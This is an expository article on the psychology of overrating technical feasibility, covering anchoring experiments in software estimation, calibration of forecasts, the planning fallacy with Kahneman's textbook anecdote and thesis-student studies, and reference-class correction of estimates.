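# Why people overrate the feasibility of hard technical goals: anchoring, motivated reasoning and optimistic comparisons

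## What it means to overrate a goal's feasibility

A feasibility judgement is an estimate of whether particular people can reach a goal by a certain date with the resources they have. Engineers make such judgements before they sign contracts, and governments make them before they fund research programmes. Overrating a goal's feasibility means giving it a better chance than the evidence supports. People can overrate a goal's feasibility and still reach it, just as they can miss a goal they assessed soundly. Psychologists have studied such errors for more than half a century. Political philosophers, who argue about which reforms a government can achieve, later began to ask what "feasible" means, and their distinctions are useful for technical goals too.

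### Four questions inside "can it be done?"

People who ask whether something can be done may be asking any of these:

1. Is the goal logically and physically possible?
2. Could anyone reach it, given enough time?
3. Can these people reach it with these resources?
4. Can they reach it by this date?

A goal can be possible without being feasible. In *The feasibility issue*, Southwood points out that no law of logic or nature stops him from eradicating poverty single-handedly, but nobody would call that feasible. What people know also matters. In *Feasibility Four Ways*, Hamlin (2017) separates absolute feasibility, which depends on physical limits and the true laws of science, from relative feasibility, which depends on what people have found out so far. In his example, space flight in the early twentieth century was feasible in the absolute sense but infeasible relative to the knowledge of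 the day.

Philosophers disagree about the exact test for whether a goal is feasible for particular people. In *Political Feasibility*, Gilabert and Lawford-Smith start from the rough idea that a feasible state of affairs is one "we could actually bring about". Southwood and Geoffrey Brennan proposed that a goal is feasible for someone who would be reasonably likely to succeed if they tried. This test sets aside mere unwillingness, so invading Tuvalu is feasible for Australia even though Australia is almost certain not to do it. David Wiens instead asks whether the goal is possible with present resources, in which he includes money, technology, institutions and motivation. Southwood objects that this counts flukes as feasible, because a person with ordinary resources could win ten lotteries in a day. The objection also applies to engineering, where a plan that works only if every gamble succeeds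 is a poor reason to call a goal feasible.

Feasibility comes in degrees when a goal has a deadline. Southwood notes that closing a set of detention centres this year is more feasible than closing them this week, whereas bare possibility is normally all or nothing. So a question about whether a goal can be met by a deadline should usually be answered with a probability rather than a plain "yes".

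Suppose a town wants to replace a road bridge over a small river before school starts on 1 September. A councillor asks the engineer whether it can be done, but doesn't mention the date. The engineer considers the thirty-metre span and the weight of the buses, and says yes. She's right, because steel beams cross much wider rivers and any competent bridge builder could put this one up given a few years. But the town has only one contractor, who owns one crane and is busy until June, and it can pay for only a single shift. The clerk writes "feasible" next to the date in the minutes, and the council then treats the engineer's answer as if she had said the bridge could be finished by 1 September.

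A plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even when each of its steps will probably succeed. Suppose that seven things must go right for a bridge to open on time (the permit, the steel delivery, the water level and so on), and that each has a 90% chance, independently of the others. The chance that all seven go right is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. People tend to overestimate such chances. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people chose between two bets. One paid if they drew a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back. The other paid if they drew a red marble once from a bag that was half red. Most people chose the seven draws, even though that bet had a 48% chance of winning and the other had 50%. Tversky and Kahneman attribute this to people starting from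 the 90% and not adjusting down far enough. They expect the same error whenever a plan needs every step to succeed.

Ordinary language makes it easier to mistake a possible outcome for a probable one. Teigen (2025) observes that phrases such as "a chance" and "a possibility" draw attention to the outcome, while "a doubt" reminds the listener that it may not happen. When Juanchich et al. showed people a range of outcomes and had them complete a sentence about what was possible, they most often picked a value at the end of the range. Yet people who put a number on the word "possible" typically choose around 40 to 50%, according to *A pragmatic view of verbal probabilities* (2013). *Can > Will* (Teigen and Filkukova, 2013) makes the same point about "can": predictions of what can happen are extreme, but people believe them to be probable. An engineer who says that the bridge can open by September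 may therefore have the best case in mind while the council hears something like even odds. The experiments did not involve planning a bridge, so applying their results to this example is a guess, though a reasonable one.

Everyone agrees about the physics of a bridge, but there is much less agreement about artificial intelligence. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. People disagree about whether anyone could align a superintelligence, even with unlimited time. If it is possible, whether a particular laboratory can do it within a few years is a separate question.

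### Where estimates come from

The engineer can forecast the opening date in two ways. If she takes the inside view, she adds up the weeks her plan allows for each stage, such as the foundations and the beams, and arrives at late August. If she takes the outside view, she looks up when the county's last twenty small bridges opened and compares those dates with the ones their builders had promised. Those twenty bridges are her reference class, the set of past projects on which she bases the forecast. Choosing the set takes judgement. A colleague could argue for using all the county's roadworks, or only bridges on flood-prone rivers, and the forecasts might differ by months.

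The planning fallacy is the habit of predicting that one's own project will go better than similar past projects, despite knowing how those went. The engineer commits it if she knows that sixteen of the twenty bridges opened late but still writes "late August" because her own plan looks sound. In their book on predicting how long work takes, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen say that people frequently underestimate the time an activity needs. An estimate can therefore be right about the steel and the contractor and wrong only about the deadline.

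Anchoring is the pull of an estimate towards a number considered beforehand. If a councillor mentions twelve weeks before the engineer has done her sums, her estimate may come out closer to twelve weeks than it otherwise would have. In motivated reasoning, the conclusion a person wants affects how they search for and weigh evidence, usually without their noticing. An engineer who wants the September date might accept a supplier's promise of early delivery at once, but phone three other suppliers if the first warns of a delay.

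Anchoring and motivated reasoning can produce the same overoptimistic date, but they are separate causes. Tversky and Kahneman say that the errors they describe don't come from wishful thinking, and they report that paying people for accuracy did not reduce anchoring. A stray number can sway someone who has no stake in the answer, while someone with a large stake can reason towards the answer she wants without having heard any number. The remedies may also differ. For example, keeping the councillor's twelve-week figure from the engineer would not change her hopes for September.

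Strictly, "anchoring" refers to an effect of numbers. The abstract of *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes adjustment from an anchor as something people usually do in numerical prediction. Writers on technology often extend the word to comparisons, such as the argument that a country which landed people on the moon can surely cure a disease. That argument contains no number to adjust from. It may still influence people, perhaps through a different mechanism (one vivid success comes to mind more easily than many dull failures), but experiments with numbers can't establish that it does, so the extension needs its own evidence. A "false anchor" is a starting number or comparison that carries little information about the goal but still shapes the estimate. It is reasonable to start from an informative number. If the last twenty bridges took thirty weeks on average, an estimate should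 stay close to thirty weeks unless there is a reason to move it.

### Telling bias from bad luck

The bridge might open late, in November, because the engineer was too hopeful or because the river flooded for the first time in forty years, so we can't tell from one delay alone whether the engineer overrated the plan's feasibility.

A series of forecasts is usually judged by its calibration, the match between stated probabilities and results. If a forecaster is well calibrated, people reach about 80% of the goals she rates at 80%. If they reach only 70% of them, she is overconfident, and if they reach 95%, she is underconfident. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviewed the research and found overconfidence in most tasks. Weather forecasters, who had put probabilities on their forecasts for years, were quite well calibrated. Other people did badly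 when asked for a range that the true value of an unknown quantity should fall outside only 2% of the time. It fell outside in 20 to 50% of cases. Many of the tasks were closer to quiz questions than to engineering, so the results show that overconfidence is common but are weak evidence of how large it is for hard technical goals.

Lichtenstein and colleagues stress that a single false forecast does not discredit a probability. But if someone rates 10,000 independent statements at 70% and only 25 are true, something is plainly wrong with the ratings. Most real records fall between these extremes, and for those we can calculate how likely the result would be if the forecasts were sound. Say a research director gives each of ten independent goals an 80% chance, so she should expect eight successes, and her teams reach five. If her forecasts were sound, the chance of exactly five successes would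 be 252 (the number of ways to pick five goals out of ten) times 0.8 to the fifth power times 0.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.6%. Adding the chances of four, three, two, one and none brings the total to about 3.3%, so about one sound forecaster in thirty would have a record this poor. That is a good reason to suspect overconfidence, but it does not mean there is a 97% chance that she is overconfident, because that chance also depends on how trustworthy she seemed before.

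Whether the goals are independent matters a great deal here. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) argue in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* that forecasters who don't learn the results as they go along should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. If all ten goals depend only on one new alloy, which has an 80% chance of working, there is a 20% chance that the director's teams reach none of them, even though her forecasts were sound. Technical goals often share a budget, a method or a key assumption, so ten failures may be little more evidence of overrating than one.

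A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing which goals will succeed. The Brier score, a common measure of forecast accuracy, counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0 and averages the squared gaps between forecasts and results, so lower is better. The director's five successes give 0.04 each and her five failures 0.64 each, for an average of 0.34. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe the meteorologist Allan Murphy's method for splitting such a score into parts. The director's score is 0.25 for the uncertainty in the outcomes themselves, plus 0.09 for poor calibration (the square of 0.8 minus 0.5), minus 0 for resolution, which is the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Her resolution is zero because she gave every goal the same chance of success. If she had said 50% each time, she would have had no calibration error, but she still couldn't have identified the five projects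 worth funding.

Few people keep such a tally. Tversky and Kahneman remark that nobody naturally groups events by the probability they once gave them, so a person may never discover that only half of the events she called 90% likely happened. The tally also has to include deadlines that were met, because a list of famous missed deadlines would look just as bad if forecasters were right most of the time. And it must count errors in both directions, since bias differs from bad luck in pushing errors mostly one way across many forecasts. Someone who is too pessimistic as often as she is too optimistic is imprecise but not biased.

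Experimenters can detect bias without waiting years for results. They give two groups the same question and change one feature that has no bearing on the answer. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the irrelevant feature must have caused the difference. In the best-known example, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it showed. Each person then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% in the group that saw 10 and 45% in the group that saw 65. This reveals a bias whatever the true percentage is, because the number on the wheel had nothing to do with the United Nations. The design can't show how much a similar effect matters outside the laboratory, where the numbers people hear are often somewhat informative.

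When everyone knew the odds were long, failure is especially weak evidence that people overrated a goal's feasibility. An investor who pays one million dollars for a 10% chance of thirty million has made a good bet on average, even though she will lose the money nine times in ten. Public research can work the same way. Hamlin gives the example of a disease that nobody can eradicate yet because no vaccine exists. Wanting to eradicate it may still be a reason to fund the search for a vaccine. A target also isn't necessarily a forecast. The town's engineer may set a deadline of 1 September to hurry the contractor while privately expecting the work to finish in November. If so, missing the deadline is no evidence that she judged badly.

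## How stray numbers shift software estimates

Tversky and Kahneman had rigged their wheel of fortune to stop at either 10 or 65. These anchors were 55 points apart, and the two groups' median answers were 20 points apart, a ratio of 20/55, or about 0.36. Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index. It is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their answers move one for one with it. Because the units cancel out, we can use the index to compare an experiment on percentages with one on months, but only roughly, since it also depends on how extreme the anchors are.

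Software estimates are a better test for technical goals than quiz questions. Developers estimate how long work will take as part of their job, and they typically rely on judgement even though formal models exist, as Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik note in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*. They cite a review that found software projects take 30 to 40% more effort on average than estimated. Stray numbers could account for some of that optimism if they shift these estimates too.

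### Two months, twenty months or no number

Aranda's master's thesis, *Anchoring and Adjustment in Software Estimation* (2005), describes an experiment in which 23 people estimated how many months a team would need to build a program for analysing foreign trade statistics. Everyone read the same ten pages of requirements and three pages about the client and the team, except for one remark by a manager at the client. In one version, the manager admitted that he had no experience with software but guessed that the work would take about 2 months. In another, he guessed 20 months. Both times he added that he might be wrong and would wait for a better estimate. In the third, he gave no number.

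The nine people who read "2 months" gave a mean estimate of 6.8 months, the six who read no number gave 8.3, and the eight who read "20 months" gave 17.4. The anchoring index is therefore 10.6/18, or about 0.59, well above the figure for the wheel. The pattern was much the same among participants who had estimated real projects before. Participants also stated how far off they might be, on average 26% either way, but this didn't make up for the anchor. The longest duration the 2-month group considered likely averaged 8.7 months, while the shortest the 20-month group did averaged 12.8.

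Most of the participants were graduate students, and nobody built the program, so we can't say which group was most accurate. The experiment also does little to explain why people overrate goals, because a low number is what makes a project look easier than it is, and here the low number had little effect. The gap of 1.5 months between the 2-month group and the group without a number could easily be chance. The high number did shift estimates. Aranda suggests that estimators may already be optimistic without being given a number, that 2 months may have been the wrong choice of low anchor, or that the groups were too small.

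### Estimates checked against a clock

Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2019), in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation*, used larger groups and timed the work. They asked 93 people in a Sydney laboratory to judge whether inequalities between two-digit numbers were true, until each person had 400 right answers. Everyone did this three times and estimated the duration before each round. Before the first round only, one group had to say whether the task would take more or less than 3 minutes, another had to say whether it would take more or less than 20, and a third got no such question. The room had no clocks, and nobody told the participants how long they had taken. Participants earned 4.50 Australian dollars for an exact estimate and lost 5 cents of that for every second of error.

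| Group | Round 1: mean estimate | Round 1: mean actual time | Round 3: mean estimate | Round 3: mean actual time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about 3 minutes | 6.6 min | 12.5 min | 8.7 min | 10.5 min |
| No question | 9.6 min | 12.4 min | 10.1 min | 10.2 min |
| Asked about 20 minutes | 14.5 min | 13.2 min | 12.9 min | 11.0 min |

In the first round, people who had considered 3 minutes expected to need about half the time they took, and 84% of them guessed too low. In the third round 61% still did, although their estimates no longer differed clearly from those of the group given no number. The 20-minute group got faster with practice but didn't lower their estimates enough to match. The anchoring index, calculated from the medians, fell from about 0.55 in the first round to about 0.35 in the third. The group given no number also guessed too low at first, which fits Aranda's guess that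 people are optimistic from the start, but they had corrected this by the second round.

Experience helped so little partly because the anchor also affected people's memory of the task. After the last round, Lorko and colleagues asked the participants how long the task had just taken them. People who had considered the 3-minute anchor within the previous hour remembered a shorter task than the others did. A team that keeps no record of its hours may therefore base its estimates on durations it misremembers. The average duration of the completed rounds predicted the duration of the next round better than people's own estimates did, with or without an anchor.

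### What happened when companies did the estimating

Laboratory conditions differ from those in which companies bid for contracts, so Magne Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad paid 46 outsourcing companies from various countries to estimate the effort for the same five software projects, an experiment that Aranda (2011) reviews in *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*. They randomly gave each company either the original specification or an altered one. In some altered versions, they mentioned how little effort had gone into the old system or that the client expected an unrealistically low cost. In others, they set a short development period or fitted the same content into fewer pages.

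The effects were much smaller than those of similar changes in laboratories. Aranda, who counts his own experiment among the laboratory studies with larger effects, writes that the effects mostly appeared to be present but were often too weak to be statistically significant. Some alterations, such as shortening the text, added no number and so were not strictly anchors. The design also compared a misleading specification with a neutral one, and the weakest result in Aranda's own data came from comparing a low number with no number. Even so, this is the best evidence here on what happens in practice, because the companies were doing paid estimation work. An index of 0.5 or 0.6 is probably too high for the effect of a client's remark on a company's bid.

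### Why a number pulls an estimate towards it

Tversky and Kahneman themselves attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment, which the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described as a repeated cycle of adjusting and checking. An estimator who has just read "2 months" might find anything from 8 to 14 months believable. She considers 2 months, finds it too short and adds two. She finds 4 and then 6 too short as well, and stops at 8, the first figure she believes. A colleague with the same believable range who starts from 20 months works down the same way and stops at 14. Both stop at the edge of the range nearest their starting number, when they should have looked for its middle.

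Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, turned this loop into a formula that they could test. If a person makes one jump after every pause, and all jumps are the same size, then after time *t* she has moved by

⌊*t* / pause⌋ × size of jump

where the brackets mean rounding down. She stops moving once she has made her last jump. With jumps of two months and pauses of five seconds, our estimator gets from 2 to 8 months in fifteen seconds. If someone interrupts her after twelve seconds, she has made only two jumps and answers 6. People in a hurry should therefore stay closer to the anchor.

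Röseler and colleagues ran four preregistered studies with 898 people in total and found no such effect in any of them. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing a hint that was about half or twice the true length, and some of them had only two minutes for the whole list. The hints strongly affected the estimates, which averaged about 1,570 kilometres longer after high hints than after low ones, but the time limit did not significantly increase this effect. The researchers conclude that this version of the model should be abandoned.

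I would be wrong to call one-directional adjustment refuted altogether, and they don't claim that either.

The people with a time limit finished in about half the time but didn't report feeling more rushed, so they may have made each jump faster rather than making fewer jumps. Two of the four studies used unusual answer formats, and anchoring largely disappeared in them, which left little for time pressure to strengthen. When other researchers asked people in a price negotiation to write down every step, those people moved in one direction, by smaller and smaller amounts. Röseler and colleagues still consider some kind of adjustment model the most promising route.

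Another explanation is that the number affects which facts people remember. When a manager asks whether a project will take more or less than 2 months, the estimator first considers whether it could take 2 months and looks for facts that fit, such as the team's experience and the simple reports. Those facts are still fresh in her mind when she makes her own estimate, so it comes out low. If the manager had said 20 months, she would have thought of the vague requirements and the client's demanding users. Psychologists call this account selective accessibility. It was influential for years, but other teams failed to replicate a key result, and Röseler and colleagues now treat it as falsified.

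Frederick and Mochon proposed in 2012 that a stray number distorts the response scale without changing how people see the project. After an estimator sees "20 months", 8 months sounds short. If she thinks the project is fairly long, she may then write down 15 months instead of 9, even though her beliefs about the work haven't changed. Bahník disputes that this can fully explain the effect in a 2021 paper, *Anchoring without scale distortion*. The distinction matters little to a client, who plans with the number in the contract.

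Finally, the estimator may read the number as a hint. Someone who mentions 2 months might know something, and it is often sensible to give weight to what others say. This can't explain the effect of the wheel of fortune, which people believed was random. It also doesn't easily explain an earlier experiment that Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen describe in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*. The software professionals knew that the customer wasn't competent to predict the time, but the customer's expectation still strongly affected their predictions. Afterwards, they said that it had affected them only a little or not at all.

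*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preprint reporting a preregistered study of 1,968 people, again supports adjustment, along with accounts in which anchors affect noisy judgements more. Anchoring was stronger when people had to keep something else in mind, and weaker when the anchor carried less information about the answer. The first result is hard to reconcile with Röseler and colleagues' finding that time pressure makes no difference. Several of these processes may well operate at once, as Shepperd and colleagues suggest, so a remedy that relies on a single explanation would be risky.

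### When anchoring is strong and when it is weak

Schley and Weingarten (2026), in *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 anchoring results. Among the 1,280 that compared high anchors with low ones, the average effect was a Hedges' *g* of 0.825, meaning the two groups' mean answers were about 0.8 standard deviations apart. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the high group gives a larger number than about 80% of the low group. The effect remained large after corrections for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results.

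Results varied widely around that average. *I²* was about 94%, which means that nearly all of the variation between results reflects real differences between the effects rather than chance. Schley and Weingarten found small effects or none when a number was merely in view, when it measured something else (such as a weight before a question about a price), or when it was visibly random. Effects also tended to be smaller when experimenters paid for accuracy or tried to counteract the bias. The wheel of fortune, the most famous demonstration of anchoring, therefore uses one of the weaker kinds of anchor. A manager's guess about a project's duration, by contrast, is in the same units as the answer and sounds relevant.

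Payment protects against anchoring less than this list implies. Studies that pay their participants may differ from unpaid studies in other ways, so comparing them can mislead. An earlier preprint of the meta-analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, included an experiment that varied payment directly and found that payment did not reduce anchoring. This agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's report, and with Lorko and colleagues' finding that errors persisted among paid participants.

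Companies so far have no good way to identify people who resist anchors and assign estimation work to them. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, collected 41 studies in which 9,825 people had each answered several anchoring questions. If some people were consistently easy to sway, those swayed a lot by one question would tend to be swayed by the others too. The average correlation between questions was about 0.13, while researchers usually want at least 0.3. At that correlation, a test with six questions, the typical number, would have a reliability of about 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1, and reaching the customary 0.8 would take about 28 questions. People may still differ in susceptibility, but these measurements are too unreliable to support claims that clever or narcissistic people are more or less prone to anchoring.

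### A workshop for developers

Companies that can't select resistant people might train the ones they have. Shepperd and colleagues tested this with 410 professional developers from 15 companies in seven countries. Half were asked whether they had written more than 1 line of code per hour on their last project, and the other half whether they had written fewer than 200. All then estimated their actual rate. Here the high number is the one that encourages optimism. Before this task, 118 of the developers had attended a two-to-three-hour workshop on biases in judgement, including anchoring.

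The anchors had an effect of *d* = 1.19 across all participants (*d*, like *g*, is measured in standard deviations). According to the results section, the workshop's own effect was 0.72, the difference between estimates made with and without it. The paper's abstract gives 0.72 right after 1.19, as the figure for developers who had attended the workshop, so it looks like a reduced anchoring effect. The change in anchoring is easier to see in lines of code. Shepperd and colleagues compared countries with roughly similar estimates, using means that leave out the highest and lowest fifth of the answers. Without the workshop, the high-anchor group estimated 86 lines an hour and the low-anchor group 13, a gap of 73 lines. With the workshop, the groups estimated 31 and 10, a gap of 21.

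This is a large reduction, but the workshop may not have caused all of it. The developers who didn't attend came mostly from an earlier experiment, so the training was not randomly assigned. The task followed straight after the workshop, so nobody knows whether the benefit lasts a week. If the workshop had freed people from anchors, the low-anchor group, who had considered 1 line an hour, should have given higher estimates, but their mean fell slightly. Perhaps the workshop mainly taught developers to be more modest about their productivity. That would still help a manager whose plans are always too hopeful, but it would do harm where people are already too cautious.

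### Target dates set before anyone has estimated the work

When a director announces a date and then asks the team for an estimate, the date is an anchor of the stronger kind, because it is in the units of the answer and comes from someone who might know something. Suppose the team would have estimated 24 months on its own, and the director names 12. The low number moved the mean estimate about a quarter of the way towards itself in Aranda's experiment, and nearly half of the way in the first round of Lorko and colleagues' experiment. Shifts of that size would lower the team's estimate to between 18 and 21 months. The field experiment suggests that the true shift may be smaller, and nobody has run such a test on a two-year project. Whatever the size of the shift, the director can't treat the team's estimate as an independent check on the date.

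A fixed date also leads teams to ask how much they can finish in time instead of how long the work will take. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik tested both questions on 54 employees of a web-development company. One group estimated the total effort for a small system, and their median answer was 220 work-hours. The other group first said how many of its features the company could deliver in a first week of 30 work-hours, then estimated the rest. Their median total was 85 work-hours. A second experiment with other professionals gave medians of 200 and 120, but the answers varied so much that this difference could be chance. The researchers think the 30 hours acted as a low anchor, and they advise managers and clients to avoid the second way of asking.

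The simplest precaution is to collect estimates from people who have not yet heard the date. Aranda recommends this but admits that it is often impractical, because estimators work closely with clients who mention dates all the time. He doubts that warnings help much, since earlier studies found anchoring even in people who had been told about it. If the date is already known, records of how long similar work took are a better check than asking the same team again.

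Some directors set an early date, hoping that people will work faster. Aranda cites research suggesting that estimates influence how much effort a software project takes. In Lorko and colleagues' experiment, though, people who had considered 3 minutes worked no faster than those who had considered 20. All of them were already being paid more for speed, so the low number may have had little further effect on their pace.

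## Why plans run late: student theses and large projects

In Lorko and colleagues' experiment, even the group that heard no number guessed too low at first, so stray numbers can't be the only reason people underestimate how long work will take. In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) described another reason, which they named the planning fallacy. They had noticed that scientists and writers keep setting schedules they can't meet, even after missing many earlier ones.

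### A textbook that took eight years

Kahneman had seen this in his own work. In the 1970s he put together a team to write a textbook on judgement and decision making for Israeli high schools. The team included experienced teachers, some of his psychology students and Seymour Fox, an expert in curriculum development. After about a year of Friday meetings, they had a detailed outline and a couple of chapters, and had tried out a few lessons. Kahneman recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’* that he asked everyone to write down privately how long it would take to finish a draft. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

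He then asked Fox how other teams writing a curriculum from scratch had fared from the same stage onwards. Fox said that about 40% had never finished. Of the rest, he couldn't think of any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how their own team compared with these, Fox rated it slightly below average. Yet a few minutes earlier Fox, like everyone else, had written down roughly two years, without connecting his forecast with what he knew about the other teams.

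The team talked about this for a few minutes and then carried on as before. They finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and nobody ever used the book.

The forum post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* quotes an earlier account by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, which dates the meeting to 1976 and gives the same figures. Both accounts rely on Kahneman's memory of the meeting, and Fox relied on his own memory of an unknown number of teams. Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures "surely a fluke" and doesn't count it as evidence for the outside view. We also can't tell from one team how common the error is.

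### Thirty-seven theses

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, looked for the error in a larger group. They phoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada who were close to finishing their honours theses, and asked each to predict as accurately as possible when they would submit. They also asked for the date if everything went as well as it possibly could, and the date if everything went as poorly as it possibly could. The course coordinator recorded when they actually submitted.

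| Prediction | Mean predicted time | Students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 4 of 37 |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 11 of 37 |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 days | 18 of 37 |

On average, the students took 55.5 days to finish their theses. This average is too low because it leaves out four students who still hadn't finished when the records ended two semesters later. More than half of the students missed the date they had given for the worst case.

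Students who predicted they would need longer still tended to take longer. The correlation between their best guesses and the results was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. A supervisor could have used the guesses to estimate which students would finish first, but not to schedule their examinations.

Buehler and colleagues tested whether students give optimistic dates only to impress the interviewer, or because they hope for those dates rather than believe in them. In the study, 104 students each described a university task and a private one, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. Some knew that the researchers would check their accuracy, but their predictions were just as optimistic. The students were also, on average, 74% sure of finishing the university tasks by the time they had predicted, but they managed it for only 37% of them. For the private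 tasks, the figures were 70% and 43%.

Students could finish later than they predicted and still meet a deadline. Those with a deadline for their university task expected to finish after 5.9 days, a week before the work was due. They took 11.0 days, and 81% of them met the deadline, so their optimism may have done them little harm. *Backward planning*, an article on whether it helps to plan backwards from the deadline, reports that researchers have since found the same underestimation in many other personal, academic and work-related tasks.

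### How a plan crowds out the past

Buehler and colleagues asked 78 students to think aloud as they estimated when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of a student's thoughts were about how the work would go and 3% were about what could go wrong. Another 7% were about past assignments, and nearly all of those thoughts were about assignments that had gone well.

A plan lists the steps that lead to the finished work. Each step is easy to picture, and a person checking the plan naturally asks whether the next one makes sense. The plan doesn't include the causes of past delays. Kahneman's team, for example, lost time to divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies. Each was too unlikely to put in a schedule, but a project that lasts years will probably run into at least one problem of this kind.

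Past delays are also easy to explain away. Suppose the town's bridge engineer finished her last bridge late because of a strike at the steelworks. There is no strike this year, so she sees no reason to expect a delay, although a different problem may well come up. The students Buehler and colleagues studied reasoned similarly. They blamed a past delay of their own on causes that were more temporary and more specific to that project than the causes they gave for a friend's delay.

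This gets worse as the engineer learns more about her bridge, because it seems less like the others and their results seem less relevant. Kahneman and Tversky add that people who allow a margin for delays usually make it too small, because the new date stays too close to the old one. This is another case of anchoring, with the planner's own original date as the anchor.

Buehler and colleagues tested whether reminding people of their past delays is enough to correct their predictions. They gave 123 students one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour. The computer recorded when the students finished, without their knowledge. One group only predicted when they would finish. A second group first reported how long before the deadline they usually finished such work, and the researchers told them to keep this in mind. A third group did the same, but also worked out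 when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern and described how that might happen.

| Group | Predicted | Actual | Average error, early or late | Finished by predicted time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 5.5 days | 6.8 days | 1.8 days | 29% |
| Recalled past work | 5.3 days | 6.3 days | 2.0 days | 38% |
| Recalled it and applied it | 7.0 days | 7.0 days | 1.9 days | 60% |

Recalling past work had no clear effect on the students' predictions. Applying it to the new task removed the optimism on average, but individual predictions were as far from the truth as before. Some students had become too pessimistic, and their errors cancelled out those of the optimists. This would help a manager predict the total time for fifty separate tasks, but it wouldn't help someone predict when a single task will be finished.

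It's also unclear why the third group did better. They had to imagine a less hopeful course of events, and that alone might explain the difference. Predictions that simply copied the students' usual pattern would have been far too pessimistic. The students said they usually finished about a day before the deadline, but they finished the tutorial several days before it.

In the last experiment, other students predicted when members of the first group would finish. They knew each member's deadline and own prediction, and saw that member's plans, past record or both. On average they predicted 8.5 days, but the work took 6.8. They were too pessimistic, and their error was slightly larger than the optimistic error of the people doing the work. Even those who saw only the plans predicted 8.0 days. An outsider is therefore a useful check on a hopeful plan, but these outsiders were no more accurate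 than the people they judged.

Some researchers doubt that people ignore the past as much as this suggests. In his doctoral research, Thomas found that people estimated a task's duration more accurately when they had already done all or much of it, and he takes this as evidence against the planning fallacy. In Lorko and colleagues' study, practice also helped participants who heard no number. But in both cases people had just done the same task. Someone planning a thesis or a textbook has at best done something similar, and has to decide which parts of it still apply.

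### Correcting an estimate with past results

Kahneman and Tversky wanted a correction that uses past results without throwing away what the planner knows. The planner first chooses a reference class and finds out how its members turned out. She then makes her own estimate, judges how well such estimates have predicted results, and adjusts:

corrected estimate = class average + *r* × (own estimate − class average)

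Here *r* is the correlation between estimates and results. She should use the class average if *r* is 0, because her estimate then has no predictive value, and keep her own estimate if *r* is 1. She should calculate *r* from records if she has any. If not, Kahneman and Tversky suggest asking how often she could tell which of two cases will come out higher. Doubling that share and subtracting 1 gives a rough value for *r*, so someone who is right 65% of the time has an *r* of about 0.3.

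Suppose the finished curriculum projects took 9 years on average, the team estimates 2 years, and *r* is 0.3. The corrected estimate is then 9 + 0.3 × (2 − 9), or 6.9 years.

This is more than three times the team's estimate, but it is probably still too low. The fastest team Fox remembered needed seven years, which is slightly longer. The formula works best when estimates are too high about as often as they are too low. Kahneman and Tversky give the example of an editor who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. With an *r* of 0.6, the corrected forecast is 8,800. The editor's high estimate is a sign that this book is better than most. But if every curriculum team says "two years" after its first year, that estimate is no sign that a team is fast, and the forecast should be nine years.

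The formula can still leave a large error, as the thesis students show. Their best guesses averaged 33.9 days, their results averaged 55.5 days, and *r* was 0.77. For a guess of 33.9 days, the formula gives 55.5 + 0.77 × (33.9 − 55.5), or about 39 days, which is still more than two weeks too short. The formula corrects estimates that are too extreme, but it removes only part of an optimism that everyone shares.

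Forecasting the overrun instead of the duration avoids this problem. The students took about 1.6 times as long as they had guessed, so a similar student next year could multiply her guess by 1.6. Another reason to forecast overruns, according to Kahneman and Tversky, is that they make different projects comparable. A new engine and a new drug have little in common, but both have budgets, so a forecaster can compare the percentages by which such projects exceed them.

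An average over finished projects also leaves out the ones that never finished. Of ten teams like those Fox remembered, four would give up. The 6.9 years (or 9) would apply only to the other six, and the team's chance of finishing at all would be about 60%. Half of all ten teams would be done only when the fifth of the six successful teams finished, which could easily be close to the ten-year limit.

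Even a good correction leaves a wide range of possible results. Under standard statistical assumptions, the range for a single project is √(1 − *r*²) times as wide as the range for its class. If *r* is 0.3, the team's knowledge of its own project narrows the range by only about 5%.

Kahneman and Tversky admitted that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure. They also expected experts to object that it almost never predicts an exceptional result, and replied that a forecaster can only get a few exceptional cases right by wrongly calling many others exceptional. That reply is good for a publisher deciding how many copies to print, but weaker for someone funding long shots.

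### Railways, bridges and dams

The outside view has had most influence on large projects, mainly through the work of Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish planning researcher. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, reports that, after adjusting for inflation, rail projects cost on average 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. New railways carried only about half the passengers planners had expected. Cost forecasts had not become more accurate in 70 years.

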